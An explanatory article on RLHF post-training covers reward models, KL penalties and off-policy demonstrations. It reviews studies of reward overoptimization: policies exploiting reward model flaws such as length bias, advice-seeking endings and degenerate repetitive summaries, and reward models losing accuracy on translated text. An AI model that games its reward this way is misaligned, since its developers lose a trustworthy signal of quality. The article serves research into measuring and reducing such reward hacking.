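# Reward model errors on rare inputs, and human-written responses as off-policy training targets

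## How reward models and demonstrations are used in training

A large language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and generates text by drawing one token after another. Developers build such a model in two phases. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, they turn this model, which continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Before post-training, a model may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

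Post-training draws on demonstrations and preference comparisons. A demonstration is a response that a person, or now often another model, wrote for the language model to imitate. A preference comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Developers use many comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that assigns each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to write responses that score well.

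Reward models and demonstrations can both mislead training. A reward model's scores are unreliable for kinds of responses that were rare in the comparisons it was trained on, and training against those scores can make such responses common. Demonstrations may contain mistakes, and even those without errors are text that the model being trained would not have written.

### The stages in order

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in $y$, each conditional on $x$ and the tokens before it.

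The first stage after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with demonstrations and adjust $\theta$ to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, $T$ is the number of tokens in the demonstration $y$, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. This is the same loss used in pretraining, except that, as Lambert notes, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the policy is trained to produce responses and not users' questions.

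A token adds about 0.1 to the summed loss if the policy already gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the policy gives it 0.01. Training pushes up a token's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so it pushes hardest on the tokens the policy least expected. The strength of the push does not depend on whether the token is right. If an arithmetic slip and a correct but unusual turn of phrase both have a probability of 0.01, training pushes equally hard towards each.

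Developers collect comparisons as well as demonstrations because good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct answer to write down. People also often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians. In the standard procedure, described in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), the SFT model itself generates pairs of answers to a set of prompts, and human annotators pick the better answer in each pair. The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model, with an added layer that outputs one number.

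To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. It makes the probability that a judge prefers one response depend only on the difference between the two scores. The reward model's loss follows from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

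$D_{\text{pref}}$ is the set of comparisons. In each comparison, $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. The score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$ is $r_\phi(x,y)$, and the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% probability, and one that leads by two points has 88%. A comparison contributes 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

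Adding the same constant to all the scores for one prompt changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter. Zhao (2026) concludes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that a raw score does not measure absolute quality. A response with a score of 3 may be excellent or merely better than poor alternatives.

In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective has two parts:

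$$\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is now a set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the current policy writes the responses. The first term is the average score of those responses. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference policy, normally the SFT model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It equals the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the current policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the current policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. $\beta$ controls how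 strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward and run an algorithm such as PPO, which updates the policy on its own scored responses in steps of limited size.

According to Zhao, the penalty limits how much the policy changes and keeps it near the responses on which the reward model was trained. The formula measures only distance from the reference policy, so the second effect depends on which model wrote the compared responses. If the SFT model wrote them, a policy that stays near the SFT model also stays near those responses. If a different model wrote them, the policy can stay close to its starting point and still write responses that the reward model has had little training to score.

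DPO and best-of-N are shortcuts that use the same comparisons. DPO trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model. It expresses a response's score in terms of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference policy's. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. It samples N responses from the policy and gives the user the one that the reward model scores highest.

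According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made these stages standard, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Recipes have grown since. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, starts with about a million demonstrations, most of them generated by other models, and ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Later recipes add even more stages. Reward models trained on preferences are still used for the many requests whose answers no program can check.

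### On-policy and off-policy data

Data is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, whether from a person, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of the field around this distinction. It separates this from the distinction between offline and online training, which is about whether the dataset is fixed in advance or grows during training.

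In the strict sense, a response stops being on-policy as soon as the policy's parameters change. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data often use the term more loosely, for anything written by the same version of the model, such as the SFT model before any preference training. The looser usage hides how the data drifts off-policy during reinforcement learning. Comparisons between the SFT model's responses are on-policy when training begins and become slightly less so with every update, while the reward model trained on them stays the same.

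Demonstrations by people are off-policy from the start. They may also be noisy, meaning that they differ from what a careful expert would have written. Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 times 24, and the policy usually multiplies 17 by 20 and by 4 and adds the results. A teacher writes that 17 times 25 is 425, and that subtracting 17 leaves 408. This answer is correct but off-policy, since the policy would rarely solve the problem that way. If the policy follows its usual method but adds 340 and 68 to get 398, its response is on-policy but wrong.

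Errors in demonstrations and off-policy text also need different remedies. If an expert corrects every error in a set of demonstrations, the text is still off-policy, perhaps more so than before. Sampling responses from the policy makes the data on-policy but introduces the policy's own mistakes, unless someone filters them out. A high SFT loss on a demonstration does not show which problem is present, because the loss measures only how improbable the text was under the policy.

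Off-policy text can show the policy something it would not have found by itself. Its drawback, according to Zhao and colleagues, is that the policy faces different situations in training and in use. During SFT the policy predicts each token after text the demonstrator wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including bad beginnings, and small errors can then compound.

### Why rarity produces error

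The reward model's loss is an average over the comparisons, so each kind of response is weighted by its share of the data. If one kind makes up 1% of the data, the loss is 0.99 times the average loss on everything else plus 0.01 times the average loss on that kind. Training can therefore reach a low total loss while the average loss on the rare kind stays high. The model then scores rare responses mostly by extrapolating from patterns it learned from common ones.

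Take a reward model that picks the preferred response in 75% of comparisons between common responses and in 50% of comparisons between responses of the rare kind, which is what a coin would achieve. On a test set with the same mixture as the training data it scores

$$0.99 \times 75\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 74.75\%.$$

The defect costs a quarter of a percentage point. A developer would have trouble noticing it: with 1,000 test comparisons, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 1.4 points either way, and it would take some 30,000 to bring that down to a quarter of a point. Now suppose that the policy, after some reinforcement learning, writes the rare kind 60% of the time. The reward model has not changed, but its accuracy on the policy's responses is

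$$0.40 \times 75\% + 0.60 \times 50\% = 60\%.$$

Perfect accuracy on the rare kind would raise the second figure to 90%, but it would have raised the first only to 75.25%, so the original data gave little reason to fix the fault.

The training objective can turn a small reward error into a jump from 1% to 60% in how often the policy writes a rare kind of response. Zhao proves that, for any fixed reward model, the policy that maximises the objective is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes the rare kind 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model mistakenly scores the rare kind half a point higher than everything else. That error is modest, equivalent to predicting that judges would prefer the rare kind 62% of the time. But the multiplier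 is $e^{5}$, or about 148, so the rare kind's share rises to 60%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it would rise only to 2.7%. The stronger penalty limits the effect of the error, but it would limit a deserved half-point advantage equally.

A reward model will score some rare kinds of response too low and others too high. Training moves the policy away from the underrated responses, so those errors cause some missed opportunities but otherwise go unnoticed. It moves the policy towards the overrated ones, so a reward model whose errors balance out on average can still make the policy worse. If training continues for long enough, the score may keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

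An input is out-of-distribution if its kind was rare or absent in the training data, and coverage is how well the data represents the responses that the policy produces. Zhao gives a short proof that no training method can guarantee a correct reward model for a kind of response with no coverage at all. Suppose that judges in two worlds agree about every kind of response in the data but have opposite preferences about a kind that is missing. The data is the same in both worlds, so any training method produces the same reward model, which must be wrong about the missing kind in at least one of them. Avoiding this error requires an assumption about how the missing kind resembles the others, and more computing power or a larger network cannot replace that assumption.

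Reward models often generalize correctly to inputs that are rare in their training data. A reward model trained on thousands of history questions where judges preferred correct answers may well score chemistry answers sensibly, and reward models would be useless without this kind of generalization. The score on a rare input may be right, but there are few human judgments to check it against. Only measurement can show how often such scores are wrong.

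### Three sources of reward model error

A reward model can give a wrong score for several reasons. One of those Lambert lists is that the network cannot fit the preferences. Three other causes are in the comparisons themselves, and they need different fixes.

The simplest cause of reward model errors on rare inputs is too few examples. If the training set has only ten comparisons for some kind of input, the reward model's estimate there depends heavily on which ten were collected. More comparisons for that kind of input reduce the error, but a hundred thousand more for common inputs may not reduce it at all.

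Annotators sometimes choose the wrong response because they are tired, misread the instructions or lack the knowledge to judge. If these mistakes are random, they do limited damage. Where careful judges would prefer the better response 80% of the time and one label in ten is flipped, the labels favor that response 74% of the time. The score gap shrinks, but the order stays the same, and enough data will recover it. Collecting more labels from the same annotators doesn't correct systematic mistakes, such as regularly choosing the more confident answer because they have no time to check facts. Some disputed labels reflect real differences in preference rather than mistakes. Liu and colleagues stress that preferences vary from person to person, and a single score cannot represent two groups of people who want different things.

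The remaining source of error is a feature that predicted preference in the comparisons without causing it. Length is the standard example, and Zhao works through it. Annotators often prefer a detailed answer because the short one left out a qualification they needed. The labels are correct and may be numerous, but length predicts the winner almost as well as completeness does, and a network can detect it more easily. The reward model's accuracy looks good as long as the two go together. When the policy is trained against the score, however, it begins to write long answers to everything, with or without the needed qualifications, and the link between length and quality breaks. More comparisons of the same kind would not have prevented this, since long answers win in those too. The reward model needed pairs in which the short answer was complete and the long one padded, but such pairs are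 rare in a dataset where length predicts preference so well.

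## Summaries of Reddit posts: both problems in one experiment

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts, and encountered both poor demonstrations and an unreliable reward model. The models are small by current standards, and summarizing a short post is no longer hard. But the paper's appendix lists who or what wrote each summary that people compared, so readers can check what range of summaries the reward model was trained on.

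Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues started with about three million posts and kept 123,169 whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. About two thirds of these posts are about relationships. The researchers used the posters' own summaries as demonstrations for SFT. They then paid labelers to make 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained reward models on the comparisons, and optimized policies against the reward models' scores using PPO with a KL penalty. The main policies had 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters, and each was trained against a reward model of the same size.

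### The posters' summaries as targets

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why imitating human-written summaries isn't enough to produce good ones. The SFT loss doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as made-up facts, from minor ones, such as slightly wrong synonyms. It also trains the policy to give probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones. Finally, the policy drifts away from its training text when it generates its own. Poor demonstrations are a noise problem, and drift is a problem of off-policy training. Failing to distinguish serious errors from minor ones would do harm even with flawless demonstrations, because a policy that can't fit everything may fit the wording better than the facts.

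Labelers chose between a policy's summary and the poster's. They preferred the 1.3B policy trained on comparisons 61% of the time, and a supervised policy ten times its size only 43% of the time. A policy that wrote exactly as the posters did would score 50%, so the supervised policy did worse than the summaries it was trained to imitate, and the smaller policy did better. For imitation, 50% is only a rough ceiling, because every policy in the test chose its most probable token at each step, which can leave out some of the posters' mistakes. Results were similar on a seven-point scale, where labelers gave the top score to 23% of the posters' summaries, 20% of those from the 6.7B supervised policy and 45% of those from the 6.7B policy trained on comparisons.

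Part of this advantage came from length, since the policies trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the preferred summary from the policy and the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the 6.7B policy's preference rate fell by about five points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised policy of the same size.

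The researchers found worse demonstrations in a dataset of news articles. On average, labelers rated an article's first three sentences 6.23 out of 7 and the dataset's human-written summary 5.54. The researchers read 143 of these judgments and picked out the 20 in which the labeler had strongly favored the opening sentences. The human summary left out a key point in 13 of the 20 and included information that wasn't in the article in 10. This is probably because the dataset's makers took "highlights" from news sites, where the writer could assume that the reader had seen the headline. Those highlights are noisy demonstrations of summarizing, and a policy that imitates them learns to state things that aren't in the article.

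The experiment does not show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, because the comparisons took thousands of paid hours under close supervision, while the demonstrations came free from Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues say that a fair test would have spent similar labor on high-quality demonstrations, which they could not afford. The experiment also does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of off-policy text. Separating them would have required at least one supervised policy trained on corrected summaries and another trained on the best of the policy's own summaries.

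### What the comparisons contained

The researchers trained four successive reward models, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point. They drew summaries from whichever policies seemed useful at the time, without a systematic plan. The table below adds up the lists in the appendix. Its last column gives the largest KL divergence between any policy in the data and the supervised model it started from.

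| Reward model | Comparisons | Included a poster's summary | Included text from a PPO policy | Largest KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Second | 41,914 | 50% | 0% | 1.2 |
| Third | 47,145 | 50% | 6% | 3.2 |
| Final | 64,709 | 44% | 23% | 19.0 |

Summaries written by the posters appeared in nearly half of all comparisons, usually against a summary from a supervised model. In use, a reward model has to score summaries from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Most of these entered the data only in the last batch, where about 12,000 of the 17,600 new comparisons included one.

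The labels were moderately noisy. Two labelers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. Discarding the least confident labels, or those from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers, did not improve the reward model.

### Training past the peak

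Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize against a reward model before its scores stopped being useful. They trained policies against the third 1.3B reward model with a range of KL penalties and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with the posters' own. Labelers liked the policies' summaries more after light optimization, but with further optimization their preference fell while the reward model's predictions kept rising, until the two were anti-correlated.

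The most optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, while no policy in that reward model's comparisons had gone beyond 3.2. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a lost job use nearly the same words. In each, somebody "stubbornly" does something, with consequences "negatively effecting" something else, and the text ends in a misspelled plea for help. The summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the reward model's scores still depended partly on content.

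The final 1.3B policy ended at a KL divergence of 18 and the final 6.7B policy at 14, both within the range that the final batch of comparisons covered. The comparisons may not have contained the same kinds of text, but the researchers stayed much closer to the reward model's data than they had when optimizing against the third reward model.

The final 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 70.8% of pairs of summaries written by the 1.3B supervised policy, but on only 62.3% of pairs written by the 6.7B policy trained on comparisons. The labelers' agreement with one another also fell, from 68.6% to about 60%, so the second set of pairs was harder to judge. The accuracy figures alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the drop came from the reward model doing worse on a different kind of input.

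The alternative at the time was ROUGE, a formula that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. The researchers ran best-of-N with N up to 2,048, selecting summaries by ROUGE or by their reward models. Summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE.

### Length and other shortcuts

Tests on edited summaries show that the reward model overrated length. Labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The 6.7B reward model preferred it 82.8% of the time. The model also preferred the original summary to a copy with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time, so it was sensitive to small changes that alter the meaning. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared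 with 76.4% for people. An appendix breakdown with slightly different totals shows no such gap for edits that added words, which the model preferred 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%.

Another shortcut, besides length, was to favor summaries that ask for advice. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to each. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the question about two times in three, while the 6.7B reward model rejected it about three times in four. Relationship problems dominate the dataset, and summaries of those posts usually should end with a request for advice, which may be how the smaller model came to favor one. The pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries look like an extreme version of the same feature, although the researchers did not test that connection.

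Later work found that response length could account for most of the gains from reinforcement learning. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) grouped responses of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human preferences, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On a dialogue dataset with model-generated preferences, 27% remained, and on technical questions with preferences inferred from upvotes, 53% remained. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the dialogue data, the length-only policy was preferred 64% of the time and ordinary PPO 63%.

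Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may themselves favor length. That cannot be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT responses produced even longer text on those two datasets but won only 48% and 52% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding by repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. The bias was difficult to remove from the training data. When they balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers no longer won more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance.

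The bias persists in recent models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model, against a reward model with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model's average answer on a benchmark of hard user requests grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to account for length, the average stayed at 1,178 tokens while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so in this case the extra length was not necessary for quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the reward model by fitting a curve to the relation between length and reward, where earlier corrections often assumed a straight line. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), plain PPO drove responses towards the maximum length the model could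 generate, and a KL penalty on the policy kept them shorter.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Stiennon and colleagues needed human judgments for every point on their curve, so a detailed curve would have been expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose score they defined as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against the proxies. They could then measure both the proxy and gold scores at any point during optimization.

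They measure distance as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before optimization, and set the initial gold score to zero. Two formulas fit the gold score, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bo}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bo}N}-\beta_{\text{bo}N}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

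The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the slope to zero shows that quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance and the height of the best-of-N peak.

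Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, where the KL divergence is about 6, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right very close to that point.

$\beta$ decreased with proxy size, smoothly enough to predict the peak for a given size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size stayed close to chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score considerably, but making four passes over the same comparisons did not.

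For a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The gold score of a 6B policy peaked at nearly the same distance as that of a 1.2B policy, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large.

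Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution responses, for which the proxy score is less closely related to the gold score. They again give length as an example.

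The main limit of this design is that it uses a gold reward model in place of human judges. One example in the appendix is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The gold model scored the best-of-10 answer, "A sponge", at 0.48 and the best-of-30,000 answer, a muddled sentence about potholes, at 0.55. The experiment can't detect overoptimization of the gold model itself, or any mismatch between labels and what people want. The gold and proxy models also came from the same family and may share errors, which would make the proxies look more reliable than they are.

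### Later measurements

A similar divergence appears with human comparisons. Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 check in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against the first model and also scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check needs no gold model, but it misses errors that the two reward models have in common, such as a bias toward longer responses.

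The formula for reinforcement learning also describes methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score, and finds that it fits with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the fall in GPT-4's preference for the trained model's summaries, so length cannot be the only feature that such training exploits.

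Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh comparisons in several rounds should reduce the damage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with small models and a gold reward model. Overoptimization shrank but did not disappear.

How the peak depends on the number of comparisons had remained unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

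$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The reasoning behind $\log M$ is about coverage. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and in their simplified model the data contains no information about any other response. If quality is normally distributed, the best of $2M$ responses lies about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, and no policy can reliably do better. Raising $K$ beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about a quarter.

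The experiments tested how peak gain depends on $M$, using a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons between responses from one fixed policy. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain, though a plain logarithm fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses, so they don't show whether the law holds when a policy is trained. They also don't show whether it holds when people supply the labels. The theory doesn't cover how proxies generalize from compared responses to similar ones.

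Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later reported that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. The experiments used judges that write out which of two stories is better. A 32B gold judge, trained on human-written Reddit stories and their votes, labeled pairs of human-written stories, and smaller judges learned from those labels. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs of human stories than judges that answered at once. But when each judge supplied the preferences for training a policy on the policy's own stories, the judges that answered at once produced the higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings. Within one training run, a judge with 79.2% accuracy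 trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the comparison between them does not show that reasoning itself was harmful.

Larger judges still helped, even when they were bigger than the policy, and so did weaker regularization. As the penalty weight fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak rating from the gold judge rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses. Smoothed estimates suggest these policies had moved by a KL divergence of less than one, so they may still have been on the rising part of the curve.

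Raychev and colleagues also report signs that their gold judge has weaknesses of its own. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line. When a different model compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the ones from training with the quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

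## Translated, reworded and dialect text: measuring reward models on rare inputs

In the Reddit experiments, summaries from an optimized policy were harder for both the reward model and people to judge. To test whether a reward model makes errors because inputs are unusual rather than hard, researchers can translate comparisons with known labels, reword them or convert them to another dialect. If the change preserves meaning, the same response is still better, so any loss of accuracy is the reward model's error.

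### Summaries in French, Spanish and German

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, made an early measurement of this kind in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023). They tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa-v3-large, which has a few hundred million parameters. The test items came from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, a dataset the reward model had also trained on. The researchers machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German and kept the labels from the English originals. The table gives averages over the three languages.

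| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries removed about 30% of the reward model's advantage over random guessing, which would score 50%, and translating the posts removed about 9%. Accuracy varied little between languages. With only the summaries translated, it ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

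Translating the posts may matter less because both summaries in a pair belong to the same post, so anything an odd post adds to both scores cancels out in the comparison. The reward model also seems to depend little on the post. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the posts with random words, accuracy fell less than they expected, so the model must get much of its accuracy from the summary alone. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which changes the responses but not the prompts.

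### Confidence on unusual text

The gap between two scores implies a confidence that the judge preferred the higher-scoring response, such as 73% for a one-point lead. A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 73% of the comparisons where it has that confidence. To measure calibration, LeVine and colleagues sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

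$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\Big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of comparisons in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of comparisons, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence within the bin. If the model is 80% confident on average in a bin but right only 65% of the time, that bin contributes 15 points, weighted by its share of the comparisons.

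The expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.5% in English and rose to 20.0% when the summaries were translated. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus the ECE, which gives 87% in English and 86% with translated summaries. In that case, accuracy fell by almost seven points while confidence fell by one. Overconfidence matters in training because the policy responds to the size of the score gap, so a high-confidence mistake changes the policy more than a low-confidence one.

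The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary how unusual the text was. One of their examples, made with a 25% chance of changing each word, contains the words "this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". When they changed a few words in the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence also fell sharply, and calibration became better than on the original English. Translated text behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, a level at which the model is overconfident.

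Good calibration on gibberish is easy to achieve. A reward model that gives two strings of random words nearly equal scores, and picks the labeled winner half the time, is perfectly calibrated but useless. LeVine and colleagues also note that the original labels may not apply to such text. Mildly unusual responses are a greater danger, and a policy that moves away from the SFT model in small steps will produce them first.

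### Detecting unusual inputs

If a reward model's confidence can't be trusted on unusual inputs, a developer might try to detect those inputs and set their scores aside. LeVine and colleagues adapted a method from classification called the energy score:

$$S=-\log\left(e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_1)}+e^{\,r_\phi(x,y_2)}\right)$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses being compared. A classifier's raw outputs tend to be higher for inputs that resemble its training examples, so low outputs, which give a high $S$, suggest an unusual input. The method needs only the reward model's scores, so it can be used when the training data and the network's internals are secret.

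The energy score detected translations poorly. The researchers measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual item ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC was 63% for translated posts, 73% for translated summaries and 77% when both were translated, where chance is 50%. If their second measure has its usual definition, a threshold that passes 95% of English items as normal would also pass 60% to 72% of the translated ones. A simple language identifier would have caught nearly all the translations. On text with randomly changed words, the model's confidence was an even worse detector than the energy score.

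Training a reward model does not keep the energy score $S$ at a consistent level across prompts, because adding three points to both reward scores for a prompt lowers $S$ by three but leaves the comparison loss unchanged. Two ordinary but bad summaries can also have low reward scores, and $S$ would then not distinguish them from two unusual ones.

The study covers one small reward model and one task, and it reports no check of the translations by speakers of the three languages. If the translation program garbled the better summary, rejecting it may have been correct. The training comparisons were in English, so French ones were probably rare or absent. But translation changed both how familiar the text was and how well it was written. LeVine and colleagues did not add French comparisons to the training data to see whether the gap closed.

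### Reward models in 23 languages

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They used RewardBench, a standard English test of chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a chosen and a rejected response. They translated it into 23 languages with Google Translate and removed items that people judged badly translated or too specific to English. They tested about two dozen models with 3 to 104 billion parameters.

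Accuracy fell by more than eight points on average for separately trained reward models, and by about as much for DPO models, whose probabilities can also serve as scores. The largest drops were more than 13 points. Language models prompted with both responses and asked to name the better one lost only three points on average. One 8B reward model scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew. Among the ten best models, the average drop was 6.2 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning (mathematics and code).

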